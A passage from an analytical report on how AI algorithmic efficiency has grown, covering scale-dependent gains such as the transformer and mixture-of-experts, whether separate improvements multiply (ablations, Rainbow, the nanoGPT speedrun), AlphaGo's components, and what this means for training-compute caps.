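By 2023 a typical notable model was trained with about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the extrapolation gives a 352-fold gain for switching from the LSTM to a transformer trained by the Kaplan rule, and a further 3.7-fold gain for changing to the Chinchilla rule. All the other improvements contribute another factor of about 2.6, which includes a factor of 2 that the team took from the literature for mixture-of-experts models. The team scaled down the gains from its own ablations because the combined gain was smaller than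 the product of the individual gains. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale.

The 2024 study's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times higher. Better data, better tokenization and many small inventions could explain the difference, as could a modest error in the exponents.

For small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the team estimates that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law implies for the same period. A university group with a few graphics chips would have gained more from buying new ones than from that decade of algorithms research, which improved efficiency by a factor of thousands for the largest developers.

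Algorithms whose benefit grows with compute affect forecasts of how far small developers will fall behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, assumes that small and large developers benefit equally from better algorithms. It proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Scale-dependent gains would delay this by making the leaders' effective compute grow faster, but would not prevent it, because the proof holds for any two rates of exponential growth.

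### One set of models, two rates of progress

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that share a mixture-of-experts design and differ only in training compute, which grows exponentially from one model to the next. Measured against an LSTM, the compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63 per cent a year, even though no new algorithm is introduced after the first model. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at 2, so its growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct for their respective reference algorithms.

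According to the extrapolation, something similar happened between 2017 and 2023, when the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold to 352-fold as compute budgets increased, even with the inefficient Kaplan rule. A statistical study that compares models by release date would count this growth as six years of algorithmic progress, although it came from running a 2017 invention with more compute. The 2024 study raised the possibility that its own estimate included this effect, and Gundlach and colleagues provide a mechanism and a rough estimate of the effect's size.

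Estimates based on benchmark scores face the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. They acknowledged that algorithms might instead raise k, the value of additional compute. Larger models would then gain more, and a single yearly rate would not describe the gain. They left the question for future work.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

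The main weakness of the MIT result is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Testing the 3,360-fold total directly would require training an LSTM with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 400 million times as much as the largest LSTM in the study. Small errors in the slope therefore produce large errors in the total. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the lines fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where it had measurements, and from 17 to 2.16 million with the constants a and b fixed instead.

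The total has changed between versions of the paper, which confirms that it is unstable. Gundlach and colleagues reported 6,930, about twice the latest figure, in the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The qualitative finding is more robust, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all of the team's sensitivity tests.

It is also possible that nobody knows how to train a large LSTM well. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but the MIT team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team tried both one and two layers, found that one was better at every size, and removed dropout, a form of regularisation that was hurting the results. But it did not repeat a full search over all settings at every size, and it acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

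Later studies have sometimes shrunk the estimated gap between two algorithms. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimiser, was much worse than the popular Adam for training transformers, but a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Researchers had also estimated that diffusion language models, which fill in a text in parallel, need 16 times the training compute of autoregressive models, which write from left to right. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) substantially lowers that estimate.

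Evidence from other fields is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies found that new architectures and optimisers hardly changed the slope.

The experiments also leave out data. The MIT team relied on published comparisons, which suggest that most historical web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested combinations of old and new datasets and training recipes. Loss is not comparable between datasets, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, they attribute a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. If the two multiply, efficiency at this fixed and modest budget nearly doubled every year, so small developers may have gained more than the MIT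 figures suggest.

It is unclear whether gains from data persist at larger compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites work in which filtering a dataset helped small training runs but hurt runs with enough compute.

The MIT study also leaves out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Forethought thinks this method probably depends strongly on scale. A model has to solve a problem some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But no one has measured how the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning changes with compute, and Forethought calls the matter "deeply uncertain". The study also stops at 2023. A critic's comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists more than a dozen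 techniques from recent Chinese models that the study did not test, including new optimisers and more compact forms of attention.

### Which other methods depend on scale

The idea that the transformer owes much of its advantage to scale slightly predates the MIT experiments. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) sorted well-known inventions into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They estimated the transformer's compute gain from the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The best earlier model for English–French had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the basic transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a more than 20-fold gain. A larger transformer matched a group of older models that had used about 50 times as much compute. The resulting range of 20- to 50-fold is somewhat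 below the MIT team's 77-fold.

They also trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time:

| Method | XLab's classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
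| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention simplify the step in which the transformer uses information from earlier tokens. Both used compute less efficiently than the baseline in the smaller model and about as efficiently in the larger one, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their classification. Two model sizes that differ by about a factor of two are weak evidence for a trend. The results are also inconsistent, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model. By the study's definition, their gains there should be above 1, but the reported gains are below 1.

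The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger one. If that decline continued, these methods would add little to a frontier model. However, the experiments ended before the models finished training, so the decline could partly reflect where training stopped.

There are far more data on mixture-of-experts models, and researchers have disagreed about whether their benefit grows or shrinks with compute. An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. It can therefore have many more parameters than a dense model for the same compute per token.

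*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) fitted a scaling law to 168 models and found that the benefit of routing shrinks as models grow. The benefit would disappear at 937 billion parameters with the best of three routing methods, and at about 85 billion with the other two. But every model was trained on the same 130 billion tokens, and the paper predicts that the cutoff would rise with more data.

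Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that this fixed amount of data produced the result, because large models trained on too few tokens do not reach their potential. They varied the amount of data and the size of the experts across more than 100 training runs. Their law implies that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. The factor of 40 is an extrapolation far beyond their runs, which used models of at most 3.7 billion parameters.

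The most convincing test comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the gain in compute efficiency from using a mixture-of-experts model instead of a dense one grows as a power of compute. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP from model-design experiments that used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They then trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

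*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that the advantage increases with model size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged, which would keep the gain fixed. Experiments since 2022 suggest that the gain more likely grows than stays fixed, but estimates of its size differ. Krajewski and colleagues report a 20-fold gain, while Tian and colleagues report a 7-fold gain with 100 times as much compute.

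The constant factor of 2 in the MIT reconstruction is therefore probably too low for current models. A factor of 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to almost 12,000. The higher total would not explain the missing progress before 2023, because developers learned to use very small experts mostly after that date. In the example of the two growth rates, if the advantage over a dense transformer doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, and compute grows about fourfold a year, measured progress against the dense transformer is about 9 per cent a year instead of zero.

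### Small trials and large surprises

Developers usually test a new idea in small training runs first. A method could be half as efficient as the existing one in a trial at 10^18 FLOP but about 100 times as efficient at 10^24 FLOP, if its advantage grew with scale as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A team that ran only the trial would reject the method, and anyone forecasting from published small-scale results would see no reason to expect a jump.

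A team can protect itself by testing at several sizes and comparing slopes. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI progress could become, raised this against the XLab study, and added that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer developers could afford runs at the frontier. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers for the XLab team that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. Both points can be true. Together they suggest that the companies with the most compute will usually recognise such a method first, and that outsiders may learn of it only when a finished model appears. (The disagreement also matters for how much automated researchers could achieve without additional compute.)

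Steady growth in compute creates the opposite risk, that forecasters will expect too much from future research. A regular rise in efficiency can look like a regular supply of inventions even if much of it comes from using one or two old inventions with growing compute budgets. In that case, efficiency will rise more slowly once the budgets stop growing. Capability would then grow more slowly than the two to three fifths of its old pace implied by a fixed yearly rate of efficiency gains. How much more slowly depends on data and post-training, where the evidence is weakest.

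### Caps on training compute

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would cap the size of training runs. One draft international agreement that Forethought discusses sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban some research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, which would gradually undermine the cap. If most of that fall came from larger training runs, the cap itself would slow it. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose historically, but only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Most of the progress at constant compute came from one change, the switch to the transformer. This weakens the argument for banning research, and a cap alone would last longer than its designers assumed.

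A cap on training compute only stops the gain from growing, however. Developers keep whatever advantage their methods have at the permitted size, and a new method whose loss falls faster with compute could still suddenly undermine the cap. If a method equaled current ones at 10^20 FLOP, and its scaling exponent exceeded theirs by the same ratio as the transformer's exceeds the LSTM's, it would match the loss of a 10^26 FLOP model with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly fifty times less. Regulators who had watched efficiency improve slowly for years would have little warning.

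A cap on compute would also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. Under a fixed compute budget for many years, they might find methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already try to do. The historical rate of algorithmic progress at constant compute would then understate progress under a cap.

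The reverse policy, letting compute grow while holding back algorithms, looks harder to carry out. Forethought considers a plan that would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research. As budgets rise, a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice, because even a poor implementation beats a carefully tuned older method. For example, a badly built transformer on a 2026 budget would far outperform any LSTM.

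## Whether separate improvements multiply

A modern training recipe contains dozens of improvements, and the teams that invented them usually reported the gain from each one separately. Forecasters commonly estimate the combined gain by multiplying, so if one method doubles efficiency and another triples it, they expect a sixfold gain from using both. Small errors in this assumption compound across many methods. Ten methods that each give a 1.5-fold gain alone would multiply to 58-fold, but if each gives only 1.3-fold when used with the others, the total is 14-fold.

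### The arithmetic of interaction

Let G_A be the compute-equivalent gain from improvement A alone, G_B the gain from B alone, and G_AB the gain from both. Then

ln G_AB = ln G_A + ln G_B + I

where I is the interaction term. If I is zero, the improvements are multiplicative. If it is negative, they are sub-multiplicative, and if it is positive, super-multiplicative. When gains of 2 and 3 combine to only 4, for example, I is ln(4/6), or about −0.41. With more than two improvements, every pair can have its own interaction term (ten improvements make 45 pairs), and so can every larger group.

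The Chinchilla scaling law gives some reason to expect multiplication. Suppose a new design makes each parameter as effective as two old ones, and a new filter does the same for each training token. Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so effective compute becomes 6 × 2N × 2D, four times as much. Two filters that remove the same junk pages would not multiply in this way, because the second would have little left to remove.

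Researchers measure the gain from a single improvement either by adding it to the old recipe or by removing it from the new one, which is called an ablation. The two methods agree only if the improvements don't interact. Suppose that A alone gives a 2x gain, B alone gives 3x, and both together give 10x. Removing A from the full recipe reduces the gain from 10x to 3x, so A's measured gain is about 3.3x. Removing B reduces it to 2x, so B's measured gain is 5x. The gains measured by ablation multiply to about 16.7x, more than the true 10x, while the gains measured by addition multiply to only 6x.

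| True combined gain | Product of gains from addition | Product of gains from ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 16.7 |

The same pair of improvements can therefore look super-multiplicative in one experiment and sub-multiplicative in another. If improvements interact only in pairs, the true combined gain is the geometric mean of the two products, as it is in every row of the table.

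### Old parts in a new transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether separate improvements multiply in their ablations of a small modern transformer. They estimate that the modern position encoding improves efficiency 1.44-fold, the modern activation function 1.17-fold, and normalising the signal before each block instead of after it 1.87-fold. Their retro transformer has the old versions of four components. They multiplied the separate estimates and expected the modern design to be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

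The team made the same comparison between the modern transformer and the LSTM. It predicted a 21.7-fold gain and measured 7.9-fold, which is about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. This closer match is hardly separate evidence, because it comes from including the switch from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Dividing out the gains from the four later changes (3.55-fold predicted, 1.33-fold measured) leaves a factor of about 6 for the switch in both the prediction and the measurement. Practically all of the shortfall therefore comes from the four later changes, whose measured gain was less than a quarter of the prediction on a logarithmic scale.

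The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gains are measured. The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes, while the separate estimates come from runs at one size. When the team compared individual training curves instead, the four changes together gave a 2.7-fold gain, nearly four fifths of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. The geometric-mean rule also supports the higher figure. If the combined gain were 1.33, the rule would imply that the gains from adding each change alone to the 2017 recipe multiply to 0.5. The changes would then have made that recipe worse on balance, and researchers would probably not have adopted them. A combined gain of 2.7 implies a more plausible product of 2.1.

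Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing the transformer to a car. A Ford Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Anyone who judged engine progress by this swap would overestimate it, and the same would happen with every other part. On this explanation, the modern components reinforce each other, so ablations exaggerate what each contributes. For example, the optimiser Adam clearly helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers, so its gain depends on the network it trains.

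### Combining old and new data with old and new models

Patel and Han, whose experiment attributed a 12.0-fold gain to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models, tested a broader kind of combination. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in optimiser, position encoding, normalisation and initialisation. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and was filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

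They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP each. To measure how scores rise with compute, they did further runs at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with at least three repeats. Every run used the same tokenizer, and for each combination and budget they looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions. The Pile dataset did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because its scientific papers and legal opinions were little help with everyday English questions, and at 10^19 FLOP the GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe.

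Patel and Han then predicted the score of each combination by adding an effect for its recipe and an effect for its dataset to the overall average. This sum explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. The other 12 per cent includes interaction and noise, which they could not separate because they ran each combination only once. They conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a particular dataset to benefit from a better recipe.

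Their compute figures suggest a larger interaction. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years (1.57^6). The separate gains multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). By this calculation, the joint gain is about a third of the product, or 71 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The published error range for the joint rate, 1.49 to 1.65, gives 11- to 20-fold over six years, so uncertainty in that rate alone does not explain the difference.

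The two findings are compatible, partly because explained variance is a poor test for interaction. Among the four combinations of oldest and newest, the gain is 1 with the old data and old recipe, 3.7 with only the new recipe, 12 with only the new data, and 15 with both. If the separate gains multiplied, the combined gain would be about 44. A purely additive model still explains 94 per cent of the variance in the logarithms of the four gains.

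Benchmark points and factors of compute are also different scales. Suppose better data adds 6 points to a score, a better recipe adds 3, and both together add exactly 9. A researcher measures the compute-equivalent gain by shrinking the improved training run until its score falls back to the old level. If each further tenfold cut in compute loses more points than the last, losing the final 3 of the 9 points takes a smaller cut than losing the first 3. The combined compute gain is then smaller than the product of the separate gains, even though the scores add. If scores were levelling off towards random guessing, the effect would go the other way. Additive scores imply multiplicative compute gains only if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

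The balance may differ in larger training runs. Patel and Han suspect that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they kept such runs stable and affordable.

### Six improvements in one game-playing agent

An older and cleaner example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari video games by estimating how many points each possible move would eventually bring. Several teams published separate improvements to it, and *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of them in one agent. The agent replayed the most informative experiences more often, counted rewards over several moves at a time, and predicted a range of possible scores instead of an average. Its network used random noise to explore and rated situations separately from moves. The agent also used double Q-learning,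 which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate future points.

Across 57 games, DQN's median score was 79 per cent of a human player's. Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, reached 223 per cent, while the best agent with fewer improvements reached 164. Rainbow matched DQN's best result after 7 million of its 200 million training frames. However, three of the improvements had separately raised DQN's score by 38, 39 and 85 percentage points. Adding just those three gains to 79 gives 241 per cent, more than Rainbow achieved with all six.

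The team then removed one improvement at a time. Performance dropped sharply without selective replay or without counting rewards over several moves. Removing double Q-learning made little difference to the median, although on its own it had raised DQN from 79 to 117 per cent. Hessel and colleagues suggest that another component already limited the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects, because it kept Rainbow's predicted scores within a fixed range. The ablation here understates the value of an improvement, which is the opposite of the Model T problem.

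### The nanoGPT speedrun

The longest public record of stacking comes from a competition, the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, and the fastest run wins. The starting point in May 2024 took 45 minutes. In October 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, described a run of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast. The project's own documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the early changes, and Brunborg lists those since January 2025. A small selection shows how varied they are:

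| Change | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimiser, Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 |
| Faster attention over longer texts | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 |
| Lower numerical precision in the output layer, with other changes | 204 s | 188.5 s | 1.08 |
| Extra inputs for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 1.06 |
| Package with a large table of token sequences, fewer layers and a new set of optimisers | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69 |
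| Hints from a lookup table built on idle processors | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95 |

The records measure time, not compute, but the two have moved together. According to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, savings that did not reduce the number of operations played a relatively minor role.

The speed-ups in such a list always multiply to the total, because contestants measure each change on top of all the earlier ones. That alone doesn't show that the improvements are independent. The size of each speed-up is better evidence. METR (2026) counted 77 records up to March 2026, with a combined speed-up of 31-fold. The first 20 cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, a speed-up of about 15 per cent per record, while the next 57 roughly halved it, at little more than 1 per cent each. Overlap may explain part of this decline, but contestants also began by adopting methods that had already worked elsewhere,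 so the later ideas may have been weaker. In a later note, METR (2026) found that the average proportional gain per contribution had held steady since January 2025, with each 1 per cent taking very roughly 16 hours of human work. Over that period, at least, there is no sign that overlap increased as improvements accumulated.

However, the record leaves out the ideas that gave no further gain when combined with earlier ones. *modded nanoGPT WR*, an account by students who set a record in 2026, describes dozens of failed experiments behind a 0.6-second improvement. Another branch of the competition lets contestants change little except the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents in that branch needed about 10,000 runs to reduce the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from 2,990 to 2,930.

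Some changes even had the opposite effect once the rest of the training recipe had changed. A language model has one table of numbers that represents incoming tokens and another that scores possible next tokens, and the two can share the same values. In November 2024, separating the tables helped cut the record from 12.0 to 10.8 minutes. Much later, a contestant joined them again and, with some retuning, saved 2.5 per cent. Two changes after that, they were separated again, but only for the last third of training. Contestants also added a kind of connection between layers for a 0.7 per cent gain, then replaced it with something simpler for a further 0.8 per cent.

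Most of the progress came from combining existing ideas. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 in the 31-fold speed-up to methods taken directly from papers or software libraries, a factor of 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and a factor of 1.6 to ideas that originated in the speedrun.

The documentation reports one test of whether such a stack helps larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the October 2024 recipe cut the cost of training by a factor of 2.5 compared with the starting recipe. At that time, it was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting recipe at the original size of 124 million parameters. The two tests used different targets, so they only roughly suggest that much of the gain carried over to the larger model.

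### Overlap, bottlenecks and complements

Improvements overlap when they fix the same flaw. In Rainbow, double Q-learning and the limited range of scores both corrected overestimation. Nobody had designed the limited range for that purpose, so a forecaster reading the separate papers would have had little reason to expect the overlap.

Separate improvements also fall short of their product when they speed up the same part of a process. Suppose attention takes 40 per cent of the time of a training step. A method that doubles the speed of attention makes the whole step 1.25 times as fast, so two such methods would make it 1.56 times as fast if their gains multiplied. Together, they cut attention to a quarter of its original time but leave the other 60 per cent unchanged, so the step is only 1.43 times as fast. Improvements to different parts exceed their product. Doubling the speed of everything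 except attention makes the step 1.43 times as fast. Multiplying that by the 1.25 from faster attention gives 1.79, but the two improvements together make the step twice as fast.

Brunborg's large gain came from using the ordinary processors, which the others had left almost idle. While the eight graphics chips train the model, these processors build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The gain is real for this competition, but much of it comes from looking up text the model never trained on, so it may be weak evidence about training in general.

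Complementary improvements can do more than multiply, because one can make another usable. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, would have been too slow to be worthwhile with the standard mathematical procedure. A fast approximation made it practical, and contestants later gained more by dividing its extra work among the eight chips. Neither change would have helped in the speedrun without Muon. The stability improvements that Patel and Han describe may play a similar role in large training runs by allowing a developer to use a bigger budget, even though they bring little efficiency of their own. Most of their value would not show up in small ablations.

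### A default for forecasters

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress estimated from whole models, such as 3-fold or 10-fold, already includes the effects of past interactions between improvements. Discounting it for those interactions would count them twice. A forecast needs the discount when it builds a total from separately measured improvements. A reasonable default is to add the logarithms of the improvements and keep about 70 per cent of the sum. Patel and Han's figures imply this share, and the MIT results range from less than a quarter to nearly four fifths, depending on the comparison. With this default, three methods worth 2-fold each would give about 4.3-fold together instead of 8-fold.

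The adjustment matters for some published estimates. With the default discount, yearly gains of 3-fold from pre-training and 3-fold from post-training combine to 4.7-fold instead of 9-fold. But nobody has measured this interaction. It could easily be positive, since a stronger base model gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on.

A forecaster who knows how the improvements work should adjust the default discount, increasing it for methods that fix the same flaw and perhaps dropping it for methods that relieve different bottlenecks. Forecasters should use published ablations cautiously, because they overstate the contribution of components that depend on each other and understate that of components that overlap.

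None of these defaults would have predicted the latest speedrun record, which was a sixfold speed-up. At the pace of January 2025 to March 2026, a gain that large would have taken well over a hundred more records. On a logarithmic scale, this one change accounts for 30 per cent of the total gain since 2024, so a forecast needs a long upper tail as well as a discounted central estimate.

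## Joining methods from different lines of research

The sixfold speed-up in the nanoGPT speedrun came from adding one more component to a familiar kind of system. Progress can depart further from a trend when researchers combine methods that separate groups developed for different purposes. This can create a new kind of system that improves at its own rate, so a trend fitted to older systems no longer gives a useful forecast. Two well-documented cases are AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and the reasoning models that appeared in 2024.

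### The parts of AlphaGo

Go has too many possible continuations for a program to play perfectly by examining them all. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. By 2015 the best programs played like strong amateurs by using Monte Carlo tree search. They simulated many games from the current position, recorded which moves led to wins, and concentrated later simulations on the most promising moves.

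Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, combined this search with the kind of deep neural network that had recently transformed image recognition. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained its networks in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict the next move of expert human players from about 30 million positions. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system.
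2. A copy of this network played over a million games against earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made the moves of the winning side more likely and those of the losing side less likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
3. A value network learned to estimate from a position which player would win.

The third stage depended on the second. When the team trained the value network on human games, it memorised their results, because the positions within a game are very similar and all share one outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the self-trained policy network play 30 million new games and took one position from each. The errors on training and new positions were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

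To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations through a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that a human expert might play, and relies more on its own results as they accumulate. At the edge of the tree, the value network gives an estimate v of the position, and a much simpler policy quickly plays the game to its end, with result z. AlphaGo averages v and z and uses the average to update Q for every move that led to that position. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

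AlphaGo's self-trained policy network was a stronger player than its human-trained one, but the human-trained network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human experts consider a variety of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning favors a single best move. They used the self-trained network only to generate games for training the value network. Its playing strength would have been a poor guide to how useful it was in the complete system.

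### What each part contributed

The team measured how well AlphaGo played with different combinations of its components. They rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means a 79 per cent chance of winning and corresponds to about one amateur rank.

| Components | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Quick simulated games | 1457 |
| Policy network, without search | 1517 |
| Value network | 1655 |
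| Value network and quick games | 2077 |
| Policy and value networks | 2177 |
| Policy network and quick games | 2416 |
| All three | 2890 |

The best commercial program, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1929. None of the three components beat that on its own, every pair did, and the full system was 961 points ahead. (Where the policy network was missing, a simpler policy suggested moves to the search.)

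Elo differences measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so the gains from two components add up if each multiplies those odds by the same factor with or without the other. Starting from quick games alone, the policy network added 959 points and the value network 620, a total of 1,579. Adding both gave 1,433 points, or 91 per cent of that total. Starting from the value network alone, the policy network added 522 points and quick games 422, but adding both gave 1,235, well above the sum of 944. As with the ablations of language models, whether the combined gain is more or less than the sum depends on the starting point. The first comparison also shows that a large jump can occur without unusual synergy between the components if two very large improvements reach the public in the same program, as they did here.

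AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How much the hardware explains

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match against Lee, Brundage (2016) argued that hardware explained much of the apparent surprise of AlphaGo's strength. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors, while AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920, along with 280 graphics chips. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo had a rating of only 2181, about one amateur rank above Crazy Stone and possibly no better than the newest version of its rival Zen. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas one or two researchers at Facebook had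 built a competing program. Brundage concluded that forecasters should adjust for hardware, data and effort before attributing a jump to new algorithms.

The comparison with one graphics chip makes the hardware look more important than it was. A second chip raised AlphaGo's rating to 2738, which was 809 points above Crazy Stone's. The largest version, with 140 times as many graphics chips and 40 times as many ordinary processors, was rated only 430 points higher. One well-equipped machine was therefore enough for about two thirds of the final lead. Hardware was also of limited use without the networks. With quick games alone, AlphaGo was rated 1457 on the same ordinary processors, far below Crazy Stone. Brundage's argument is stronger for training, since DeepMind ran 50 graphics chips for about a month to produce the networks.

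Brundage also argued that if DeepMind had started the same project ten or twenty years later, with much faster chips, the first version might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman. AlphaGo's ratings ranged from amateur to professional level depending only on the hardware, which suggests that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. The size of a jump can therefore depend on how long a workable combination goes untried while hardware improves.

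### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind produced a simpler and much stronger program, AlphaGo Zero. It used no human games, and Google DeepMind (2017) describes its play as "starting from completely random". A single network both suggested moves and estimated the winner, replacing the separate policy and value networks. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* calls this merger the algorithmic breakthrough, because it made training by self-play much simpler.

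AlphaGo Zero's training repeats a loop. Its network guides a tree search, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess because it considers many continuations. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* explains that the network then learns to predict the move the search chose and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per search.

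After those three days its rating was above 4,000, compared with about 3,700 for the best human player. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version reached almost 5,200 after 40 days. AlphaZero later used the same algorithm and network design to play chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go.

A forecaster could not have used the 2016 measurements to predict which parts of AlphaGo would be kept in AlphaGo Zero. Removing the quick simulated games had lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 713 points, yet AlphaGo Zero did not use them.

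AlphaGo Zero's simpler design still took a lot of compute to train. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the training compute of the largest AI systems rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero's jump over earlier Go programs therefore came from both a better combination of methods and far more compute.

### What reasoning models combine

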